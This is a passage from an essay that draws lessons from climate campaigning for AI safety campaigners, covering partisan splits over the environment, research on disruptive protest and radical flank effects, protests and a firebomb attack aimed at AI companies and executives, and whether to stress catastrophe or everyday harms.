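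He also argues largely by elimination. He considers broad explanations, such as the Republican belief in small government, finds that none fits every country and period, and concludes that individual choices must have caused the split. But several broad causes could have produced it together, even if none could have alone.

Heninger also doesn't work out what would have happened if campaigners had acted differently. They could not simply have created a Republican Gore. John McCain, the closest equivalent, sponsored a climate bill and became the Republican candidate for president in 2008, yet two years later environmentalists could not find a single Republican senator to support their own bill. Heninger might answer that McCain came too late. That may be true, but then the case for an earlier ally depends on a counterfactual that nobody can test.

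The failed policies may have been reasonable gambles. If they had worked, the United States would have had an energy tax in 1993 and a binding climate treaty a few years later. Gore came very close to winning the presidency in 2000. If he had won, people might now cite the alliance with him as clever strategy.

Mission creep may have come too late to explain the partisan split. Major environmental groups all embrace social justice now, but Heninger is unsure how closely the public associated them with it when the parties began to diverge on the environment. The groups may have adopted many of these positions because they had already lost Republican support.

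The most serious alternative explanation is that the split was inevitable once climate policy threatened the fossil fuel industry's survival. The agreements that Reagan and Bush supported cost fossil fuel companies very little. Unlike DuPont with its substitute for CFCs, oil companies had no replacement product to sell. Serious proposals to reduce fossil fuel use arrived in the 1990s, and the companies would have fought them whichever party environmentalists were allied with. This explains the opposition and its timing better than Heninger's account does. It does not fully explain why the companies found nearly all their allies in one party, since Democrats also represented coal and oil states.

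### The older split in Congress

Scholars who study Congress date the partisan split earlier than Heninger, who sees an abrupt change in the early 1990s. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, found that Democrats had higher environmental voting scores than Republicans from the start and that the gap grew gradually from the late 1970s. Karol considers Reagan the key figure. Reagan supported the Sagebrush Rebellion, a movement of westerners who wanted fewer federal restrictions on public land use. On this account, campaigners in 1990 faced a split that had already been growing for a decade.

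Environmental protection became a partisan issue partly because the parties exchanged regions. In the early 1970s the South elected mostly Democrats, including in the oil states of Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma. Energy and mining workers then made up 0.40 per cent of the average congressional Democrat's constituents and 0.27 per cent of the average Republican's. By 2015 and 2016 the figures were 0.24 per cent and 0.74 per cent. White southerners had moved to the Republican Party mainly for reasons unrelated to the environment, and their move turned the oil states Republican.

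Karol then tested how much of the split geography explains by looking at states with one senator from each party. Both senators answer to the same voters, so if geography had caused the split, they should have voted alike. But they were about as far apart as Democratic and Republican senators in general. The cause must therefore lie mostly in the parties themselves, including the donors, activists and interest groups each depends on. In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), Karol adds that interest groups and parties change each other, which fits the suspicion that mission creep was partly a result of the split.

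Party sorting could also have widened the gap among voters, but only a little. Liberals cared more about the environment than conservatives did even before the parties divided. As liberals gathered in the Democratic Party and conservatives in the Republican Party, the parties would have moved apart even if nobody had changed their mind about pollution. But in 1990 more than 70 per cent of both liberals and conservatives wanted more environmental spending, so sorting them into different parties could not have produced a large gap. Many conservatives must have changed their minds, or at least their survey answers, for reasons that sorting does not explain.

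### What voters learned from politicians

Most people cannot judge climate science themselves, so they rely on cues from leading figures in their own party. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how these cues can lead people to adopt opinions with little regard for accuracy. Congress had divided sharply over the environment by 2000 and the public divided later, which fits this explanation. The public probably influenced politicians too, because activists and primary voters push candidates towards stronger positions.

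People also react against the other party. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls to measure Americans' scepticism about climate change, yearly from 1986 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They then searched news coverage by computer for possible causes, and found that scepticism rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. This was also true among Republican voters. They conclude that Republicans became more sceptical partly because they kept hearing Democrats call for action.

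Many things changed over those years, so a match between news coverage and polls could be coincidence. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether party cues changed opinions. The results supported their explanation, although reading a short message on a screen is very different from watching the news for twenty years.

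Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but made no difference to their views on evolution, which suggests that the doubts about climate change did not come from a general distrust of science. The United States was the only country where conservatives who were more interested in politics were significantly more sceptical about climate change and liberals who were more interested were significantly more convinced. In a survey experiment, Tesler found signs that Americans would doubt climate change less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it.

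This research gives Heninger's account some support, because it suggests that having Gore as the face of the issue hurt it among Republicans. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* inspired a new generation of activists without changing overall opinion. Heninger suggests that Gore could have made it with a Republican such as McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. But the research also shows that campaigners had little control. They could hardly have asked the vice president to stop talking about climate change, and any other famous Democrat might have caused the same reaction.

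*Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that members' attention to climate change shifted with news stories and outside events.

Some Democrats now say less about climate change. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii removed the words "climate hawk" from his social media profile and urges colleagues to talk about energy prices, according to E&E News' *Sheldon Whitehouse takes on 'climate hushers' in the Democratic Party*. Inside Climate News' *Are 'Climate Hushers' Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told Democrats in January 2026 to ignore such advice. If Merkley and Stecula are right, quieter Democrats might make Republicans less hostile. But Schatz's message is still partisan, because he wants to tell voters that Republicans are deliberately raising their energy bills.

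### The campaign to create doubt

Dunlap and his colleagues give the fossil fuel industry and its allies a larger role. They describe a "denial countermovement" of companies, business associations, conservative think tanks and media, bloggers and a few dissenting scientists. Obama's election in 2008, along with Democratic majorities in both houses of Congress, alarmed its members. Wealthy conservatives, including the brothers Charles and David Koch, also paid for groups that organised the Tea Party and directed its anger at the climate bill.

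Dunlap and colleagues support this with the timing of the shift in opinion. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of Republicans who said that global warming had already begun to have effects fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The share of Democrats fell too, from 76 to 70 per cent. The recession began in the same period, and Republicans had a new Democratic president to oppose, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of the industry's campaign. The campaign may have helped to defeat the 2010 bill, but by 2016 the Republican share had recovered to 41 per cent.

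The origins of the denial campaign are a problem for Heninger's argument. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism*, a review of the research, traces organised denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the middle of the twentieth century, decades before environmentalists' alliance with Gore could have provoked it. But the parties kept moving apart even after the Global Climate Coalition closed in 2001 and the mainstream press stopped giving sceptics equal space a few years later. By then Republican politicians and voters knew which side they were on without the coalition's help. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) notes that misinformation flourishes in polarised countries, so the division probably made later denial campaigns easier.

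### What campaigners could have changed

Heninger accepts that fossil fuel companies and think tanks deserve more blame than environmentalists. He focused on environmentalists because other activists can copy or avoid what they did, but can't control whether an industry lobbies. This is a sensible way to look for advice, but it can make campaigners' mistakes seem more important than they were.

| Cause of the split | Who decided it | What campaigners could have done |
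|---|---|---|
| White southerners' move to the Republicans | Voters and party leaders | Nothing |
| Industry money for sceptics | Fossil fuel companies and donors | Approach undecided think tanks first |
| The 1993 energy tax and Kyoto | Clinton's administration, Congress and foreign governments | Press for better terms or withhold support |
| Gore's role as the leading voice | Gore, journalists and campaigners | Recruit and promote Republican speakers |
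| Positions on unrelated issues | Environmental groups | Stay out of them |

Campaigners had full control only over the last of these, which probably mattered least in the 1990s. Their most important opportunity was to recruit more Republicans while the party was still mixed. Recruiting them might have delayed the split or made it milder, but it is hard to believe it would have kept the oil industry and a party based in the oil states on the environmentalists' side.

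### Advice for AI campaigners

Heninger mainly advises campaigners to make friends in both parties, including among congressional staff and think tanks, and to keep trying after a split begins. Environmentalists who gave up on Republicans in the late 1990s assumed that things could not get worse, but they did. The research on elite cues supports his advice, and allies in both parties may matter even more for AI, because few voters can judge arguments about losing control of it. AI campaigners still have time, because the issue does not yet belong to either party. If voters come to associate AI safety mainly with Bernie Sanders, Republicans may turn against it for the reasons Merkley and Stecula describe. A few Republican senators who speak about it often would help the campaign more than many additional Democrats.

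He also warns against losing a fight over a badly designed bill, since both the energy tax and Kyoto gave Republicans something to campaign against. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act carries some of this risk, because Democrats and their allies introduced it and it has little chance of becoming law soon. But a bill that never reaches a vote does far less damage than a tax that a president asks his party to support just before an election. It would be more dangerous for the new Democratic majority to force through an AI law that is full of exemptions or has visible costs for ordinary users.

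Advice to avoid side causes is harder to follow, because AI safety has few members of its own and a group that refuses to discuss jobs or children will have fewer allies. Party labels can reduce support, though. In a survey experiment with 1,203 people in the rural West, calling a package of climate and economic policies "the Green New Deal" lowered support by about 9 percentage points. An AI group could work with a union on a particular bill without adopting the union's other positions or its candidates. Heninger recommends similar caution about local campaigns. Fights over data centres are a good way to meet unlikely allies, but a group that joins too many may become known only for them.

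If the clash with industry is what divided the parties, none of this will prevent a fight. The AI industry's backers were already funding political campaigns before Congress had seriously considered a strict AI law. Campaigners who expect that opposition should raise money, find lawyers and sign up local members before they need them, and look for companies that would gain from regulation. They should still recruit Republicans, because a company that wants to stop a law will look for a party to help it, and a party is more likely to help if the campaign has no allies in it.

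## Does disruptive protest help or hurt a cause?

Climate campaigners have held huge peaceful marches, blocked motorways and, more rarely, destroyed property. The marches have the best record, since in Germany they seem to have won votes for the Green Party. Activists who blocked roads in Britain became very unpopular, but they don't seem to have turned people against climate policy, and they may have helped a more moderate group. The case for sabotage is much weaker. AI campaigners have so far tried marches, hunger strikes and blockades. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

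### Fridays for Future and German voters

Greta Thunberg's school strike inspired Fridays for Future, a movement of young people who skipped school to march for action on climate change. The marches were peaceful, and up to 1.4 million people joined them in Germany at the movement's peak in 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*.

Most Fridays for Future marchers were too young to vote. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement*, tested whether the marchers changed how adults voted. They recorded 3,906 protests in 2019 and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county had travelled to them. Where participation was one standard deviation higher, the Green Party's vote share rose by about 0.76 percentage points more, or about a twentieth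 of the 15.4 per cent it had averaged at the previous elections. Turnout hardly changed, which suggests that the party took voters from its rivals.

Adults in places with many young protesters might have been moving towards the Greens anyway, so Fabel and colleagues used the weather, as Hungerman and Moorthy did for Earth Day. Rain on 15 March 2019, the first global strike day, lowered participation in later protests too. The estimated gain then fell to 0.43 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.85. Their model allows for Gelman's objection about shared weather, but a more standard calculation gave a result that was not statistically significant. The marches probably helped the Greens, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

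Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections* reports that researchers traced about 7 per cent of the Green Party's gains between 2019 and 2021 to the protests. Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism* gives another estimate, that the Green vote rose by 2 to 2.5 points in areas exposed to the protests.

Children seem to have influenced their parents. In a survey of more than 76,000 people, Fabel and colleagues found that those living with children under 18 were more likely to plan a switch to the Greens if there had been more protest nearby. They found no significant link among people without children at home. When protest activity was one standard deviation higher, local newspapers also published about 9 per cent more articles on climate change, and Green politicians posted about climate change more often.

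AI campaigners may find this hard to repeat. Germany's voting system gives small parties seats in parliament, so a parent worried about the climate could vote for a party that people already trusted on the issue. An American parent worried about AI has no equivalent party to vote for. The German movement also shrank. Its Berlin march drew about 20,000 people before the 2021 election and 2,000 to 3,000 before the 2025 election, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*.

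### Insulate Britain

Insulate Britain began blocking motorways in September 2021 to demand that the government insulate people's homes. Newspapers mentioned insulation twice as often in the following months, Energy Monitor reports. Public opposition to the group's actions also grew, and three weeks into the campaign it had risen 13 points to 72 per cent, according to a YouGov poll cited by Property Week.

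In February 2022 Insulate Britain announced that it had failed. The Eco Experts' *Half of Brits disagree with the protest tactics of Insulate Britain* reports that the government promised £6 billion for insulation that November. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and heating bills had soared, which gave ministers a much stronger reason to act than the group's motorway blockades. The Commons Library cites researchers who estimate a 10 per cent chance that the protests brought the policy forward by about a year. That averages out to about five weeks, which is modest but not bad for such a small group.

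Cathy Rogers works with Social Change Lab, a London organisation that studies the effects of protest. She told Transformer that more moderate groups working on insulation were able to make progress after the blockades. This would be a positive radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven large American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he found that radical action increased support for the moderates.

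### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil formed in 2022 and demanded that Britain stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members threw soup at van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, a protest Hoel thought was self-defeating. In November 2022 they spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of 1,415 people before and after the M25 protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group behind Britain's Climate Change Act, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent within two weeks. The Climate Emergency Fund calculates that this increase represents about 2 million people. Ostarek and colleagues linked it to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But everyone in Britain was exposed to the same news, so there was no comparison group. A rise of three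 points over two weeks also may not last.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed Just Stop Oil for three years. Davis and Finnerty have belonged to other civil disobedience groups. Just Stop Oil got far more newspaper coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. Extinction Rebellion's London march in April 2023 was at least a hundred times as big as any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil's small disruptive protests overshadowed it.

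Most of the coverage of Just Stop Oil was hostile and concerned the disruption. The *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on the group. Only 14 per cent of all articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many of the others thought it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels immediately, as its name suggests.

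The number of articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, and it tended to rise shortly after coverage of Just Stop Oil increased. The protesters may have caused some of this rise, but the government and the Labour opposition were also arguing about licences that summer, and reporters would have covered that argument anyway.

Only 16 per cent of the public, and 4 per cent of Conservative voters, had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout, but support for the group's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, fell between May and July 2023, mainly among Conservatives. It had recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues blame the fall on Conservative ministers, one of whom called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". This is plausible, because people who did not know what the group demanded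 could hardly have turned against that demand out of dislike for the group. But the insult only worked because the group was unpopular, so Just Stop Oil may have unintentionally helped the ministers.

Labour won the 2024 election and kept its policy of banning new licences. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, claiming victory. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without the group.

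### Experiments on extreme tactics

In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a movement when its protests harmed others or were highly disruptive. Feinberg and colleagues called this the activist's dilemma because the actions that attract the most attention can also lose a movement supporters.

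Two of the same researchers later found a possible benefit. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes one experiment on animal rights and another on climate change. People supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. The radicals' tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but their more extreme aims did not.

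Later experiments have given mixed results. *The Radical Flank* (by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering. In an American campaign against fracking, the radicals only made themselves less popular. The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, was also the most discouraging. It presented French people with a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. More extreme actions caused larger drops in support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, without increasing support for the moderate group.

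Other research suggests that disruptive protest hurts the activists' reputation but not their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies in Australia and Britain in which blockades and spray paint put people off the protesters but not off the wider climate movement. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that reading about activists blocking a Danish motorway or interrupting a British snooker match did not change people's concern about climate change.

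| Study | People | Tactic | Effect beyond the activists themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 in Britain | Real motorway blockade | Support for a moderate group rose |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 in two experiments | Radical tactics such as property destruction | Support for a moderate group rose |
| Dasch and colleagues | 485 in Britain, 455 in the US | Radical protest | Moderates gained in the British experiment only |
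| Anthropocene Magazine | 178 students in Australia, 511 people in Britain | Blockade and spray paint | No loss of support for the movement |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 in France | Four actions, from a march to damaging infrastructure | Support for climate policies fell |

### Why a disliked protest can still help

These studies measured different outcomes. A driver stuck on the M25 can despise the protesters and still learn from the news that British homes are poorly insulated. In that case, the protest has made the group less popular and the issue more salient.

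Experiments mostly miss the attention that a protest brings to an issue, because everyone in the study has to read about the protest. In real life, without an annoying protest, often nobody would hear about the issue. Surveys taken around real protests include the effect of publicity, but also the effect of other news that week. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a 2026 study of the German press, also notes that the conflicting findings often come from different kinds of research.

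*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, a German survey study, compared the effects of real protests. It found that concern rose by about 1 percentage point after Fridays for Future marches and by 1.6 points after civil disobedience by Extinction Rebellion and Ende Gelände, a group that occupies coal mines. The difference was not statistically significant, so civil disobedience did no worse than marching, at least on this measure.

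Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil drew attention to narrow policies that newspapers had rarely covered. Neither was likely to raise general awareness of climate change much, since nearly everyone in Britain already knew about it. AI is now in the news every day, so a blockade would probably add little to general awareness of it. A blockade might do more for a specific demand that few people have heard of, such as a ban on AI building better AI, if reporters mentioned the demand.

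The benefit to moderates depends on the public knowing who the moderates are. Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century, and half the country already supported it. Participants in an experiment learn which group did what, but newspaper readers may not. If readers think all the campaigners belong to one group, the radicals will make the moderates look worse.

### Britain's protest laws

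In 2022 and 2023 the British Parliament gave the police wider powers over protests and made it easier to jail people for disrupting roads. Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify the changes, and according to Berglund and colleagues the police used the new laws mainly against that group. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison.

Public support for punishing disruptive protesters was not due to Just Stop Oil alone. In February 2022, before the group had become known, 63 per cent of the public already supported plans to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. But Insulate Britain had blocked motorways a few months earlier, so people were not judging such tactics in the abstract. In 2023, only 29 per cent favoured prison for non-violent disruption when the question named no group, whereas most people in a 2024 poll approved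 of the sentences given to jailed Just Stop Oil members.

The sociologist Dana Fisher told Grist that governments repress activism when it is starting to work. That may sometimes be true, but governments also punish unpopular groups because doing so loses them no support. Either way, laws passed in response to one movement also apply to the next, so a British AI campaigner who blocks a road now risks a much harsher sentence than Insulate Britain's members did in 2021.

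### Sabotage and the Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front was a loose network of American activists who burned buildings and vehicles in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Its most famous fire, at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998, caused about $12 million of damage. The attacks killed nobody, but in 2005 a senior FBI official described environmental and animal rights extremism as the country's most serious domestic terrorism threat. Prosecutors charged 11 people in January 2006, and some received long prison sentences, the longest 13 years.

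The ski resort rebuilt, and the prosecutions broke up the network. "Eco-terrorism" became a convenient label for people who wanted to discredit environmentalists. It is harder to tell whether the fires reduced support for lawful environmental groups, because the September 11 attacks changed how Americans saw terrorism in the same period. The French experiment suggests they might have, because damage to infrastructure was the most extreme action it tested. Berglund and colleagues also cite a review by Gunderson and Charles, who concluded that destroying property reduces support for climate policy and makes state repression easier.

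Newspapers cover some acts of sabotage more sympathetically than others. When opponents of London's charge on polluting vehicles sawed down enforcement cameras, the *Daily Mail* called them "vigilantes" and quoted admiring members of the public. Its hostility to Just Stop Oil therefore can't have been only about lawbreaking. But saboteurs can't count on friendly coverage, and court rulings don't depend on it.

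### Hunger strikes at AI companies

In September 2025 several people went on hunger strike to protest against the development of superintelligent AI. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's San Francisco office (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, told Transformer that a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore, and that campaigners put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying."

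Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another fast outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Earlier that month the company had disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. Callender wanted it to stop work on such systems, spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on its products. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he had eight conditions and would end the fast if any one of them were met. Ferreira's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (2026) reports that Callender argued a fast of more than 40 days would be bad publicity for Anthropic, and threatened to target OpenAI next. On 2 December he was on the tenth day of his fast.

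A hunger strike breaks no law and delays nobody's journey, so the research on blocked roads is a poor guide to its effects. A strike shows commitment and attracts reporters, and does little harm except to the striker's health. Critics of the 2025 fasts argued that the tactic works best against an institution responsible for the striker's life, such as a prison, and an AI company has no such responsibility. No company stopped its work because of those fasts. Few people learned Just Stop Oil's single demand, so Callender will probably find it even harder to get eight conditions across.

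### Blockades by Stop AI and others

Stop AI, an American group opposed to superintelligence, has gone further than PauseAI by blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices. Reichstadter was awaiting trial for chaining the company's doors before his hunger strike, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). AI researchers were among the protesters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

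Most supporters of AI safety still avoid disruptive methods. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, points to a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. We might expect people who believe extinction is a few years away to go beyond conventional protest. But believing a danger is urgent does not make a risky tactic work, and a failed blockade could use up time and goodwill the campaign needs.

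Blocking a company's door annoys far fewer people than blocking a motorway. The closest action in the French experiment was occupying an office building, so a blockade would probably make Stop AI less popular while doing limited harm to the wider cause. The bigger risk may be alienating the company's employees. They can help a campaign a great deal, as Coxon's resignation showed, and they matter more to AI safety than oil workers ever did to the climate movement. Employees who have to push past protesters every morning may be slower to see the campaign as an ally.

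In a 2025 report on what kind of campaign might work for AI, Social Change Lab described most AI advocacy as slow, led by experts and disconnected from the public. It argued that social movements may suit a fast and unpredictable technology because they can press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks the climate movement benefited from groups that shared an overall goal but used very different tactics, and she was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a goal. In later research, which Transformer saw in early 2026, the organisation found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. These findings help campaigners choose a message, but they don't settle whether a blockade would gain or lose supporters.

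### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

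PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People who worked in AI also condemned it quickly, but many strangers on social media joked about it or offered to pay the suspect's bail. Such comments are a poor measure of public opinion. Support for more regulation of AI was slightly higher in October 2026 than in the previous December, so the attack does not seem to have done the cause lasting damage. However, Coxon resigned between those dates, which may have hidden a fall in support.

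The radical flank research gives no reason to think that attacking people would help, because nearly all the climate evidence comes from non-violent protest. The worst risk of an attack is that someone dies. An attack can also make moderates spend their time denying any connection with it, and it gives officials a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as suspects. Rogers told Transformer that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished".

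Transformer suggests that the attack was a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building organisations through which they could act. It points out that decades of alarming climate messages did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives. That comparison is encouraging, but climate campaigners rarely claimed that a handful of named companies might kill everyone within a few years. A well-run group can offer frightened people something useful to do, though it cannot guarantee that none of them will turn violent.

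### Can the public tell AI groups apart?

A newspaper reader could easily confuse moderate AI protest groups with radical ones. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, while Stop AI blocks doors, but their names are nearly interchangeable and few people had heard of either before 2026. A third organisation with a similar name, Stop the AI Race, held a lawful march.

The groups also share people. Reichstadter went from a blockade to a hunger strike, and PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, whose co-founder Frieda Lurken also helped found Extinction Rebellion. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat reportedly from a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both sensibly issued statements condemning violence, but doing so put their names in the same story.

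The label "AI safety" covers all of them, as well as researchers inside the companies. Transformer reports that many of the field's best-known people share donors and speak at effective altruism conferences, and that the public can hardly tell the two movements apart. Most voters will never look up who funds a campaign group, but opponents will, and they can use one shared donor as evidence that a respectable institute and a group of lawbreakers are the same operation. Leicht fears this association with "perceived crackpot protesters."

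British politics offers a test of how much a link to disruptive protesters damages an organization. The green energy businessman Dale Vince had given money to both Just Stop Oil and the Labour Party, and Conservative politicians and newspapers constantly mentioned the connection. Labour still won the next election easily. But the party was more than a century old, and British voters already knew what it was. A small AI institute that most people first hear about through a scandal would have a much harder time defending itself.

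Moderate AI safety groups could distinguish themselves more clearly from disruptive ones by choosing distinctive names, publishing their rules on lawbreaking and avoiding donors who also fund blockades. Separate funding would be hard to arrange because the field has so few large donors, and a moderate group might have to turn down money it badly needs. Raising more from members would reduce this problem.

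## Should a campaign stress catastrophe or everyday harm, and which allies should it seek?

Frightening messages about climate change are effective at getting people to share them, but they are less effective at winning support for policies and can put off skeptics. In surveys about AI, people worry much more about jobs than about extinction. Both findings give AI campaigners reason to talk about everyday harms. But a campaign built on those harms could win laws that do little to prevent loss of control over AI, and the allies it attracts may drive other supporters away.

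### Alarming messages in 63 countries

The largest test of climate messages is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a passage of literature for comparison. One message was "doom and gloom" about the consequences of climate change, and one exercise was to write a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what the writer was doing about the problem.

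Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes, and chose whether to share a fact about food emissions on social media. Finally, they could volunteer for the tedious task of checking up to eight pages of numbers. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, the most of the 11. But it seems to have reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change, and people who saw it planted fewer trees. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent, and worked on almost everyone from sceptics to firm believers, but people who wrote one also planted fewer trees.

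The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the length of the exercises, some still reduced planting, but five others increased it. Most of the effects were small, partly because participants already believed strongly in climate change.

In a linked experiment, neither academics nor the public could predict which messages would change behaviour, so campaigners should test theirs before spending money on them. A gloomy message may still suit a campaign that nobody has heard of, but it looks like a poor choice for winning over undecided voters or persuading people who have shared a post to give a day of their time.

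### What happened to the 1.5°C limit

Campaigners often make a danger feel urgent by naming a limit or a deadline. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. *The hard road back from overshoot* (2026) describes how the 1.5°C limit entered court rulings, national policies and business plans.

Laboratory experiments suggest that a clear limit helps people cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews games in which players must each give up money to keep the group from crossing a limit beyond which everyone loses heavily. Groups that knew exactly where the limit was usually stayed within it. Cooperation collapsed in groups that were unsure where it was, although they still did better than groups with no limit.

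The difficulty came when the world reached 1.5°C. According to a climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people had come to see the figure as a cliff edge, though scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. In 2024 the average temperature for a full year exceeded 1.5°C for the first time. This did not formally break the limit, which refers to a longer average, but in September 2026 a United Nations report called the breach unavoidable. Scientists now wanted to limit how far and for how long the world would exceed it, according to The Irish Times' *Battle lost to limit global heating to 1.5 degrees* (2026).

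Campaigners had to explain why people should keep trying, so they adopted slogans such as "every fraction of a degree matters". The Weather Network headlined a 2026 article *Yes, passing 1.5 C of global warming is cause for alarm*, adding "but not despair". Asayama (2021) had warned that people who see a threshold as a point of no return find it hard to imagine any future beyond it. The geographer Mike Hulme told Grist that the 1.5 C goal had been practically impossible from the start. He thinks people care about how climate change affects their lives, not about global temperature readings.

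AI campaigners have also set limits and deadlines. In the March 2023 letter, they asked labs not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, a limit that labs passed long ago. Jacob Coxon warned of extinction within the decade. If a predicted date passes without a disaster, opponents will call it a false alarm. If companies cross a line that campaigners called fatal, supporters may conclude that it is too late to act. A limit attached to a rule, such as a test that a model must pass before release, is safer because everyone can see where it is and campaigners still have something to campaign for if a company crosses it.

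### Which AI harms people fear most

According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an Anthropic survey found that 64 per cent of people worried about job losses, while rogue AI came last at 27 per cent. Transformer reports that in a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic, extinction came last in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high.

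By contrast, about eight in ten Americans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026. The questions differed, and people who are asked to rank their fears have to put something last. "Keeping AI under human control" also sounds like common sense, while many people think of extinction as science fiction. Campaigners can therefore ask for human control without first persuading anyone that AI might kill everybody.

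### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this distraction benefits AI companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about its present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

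The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

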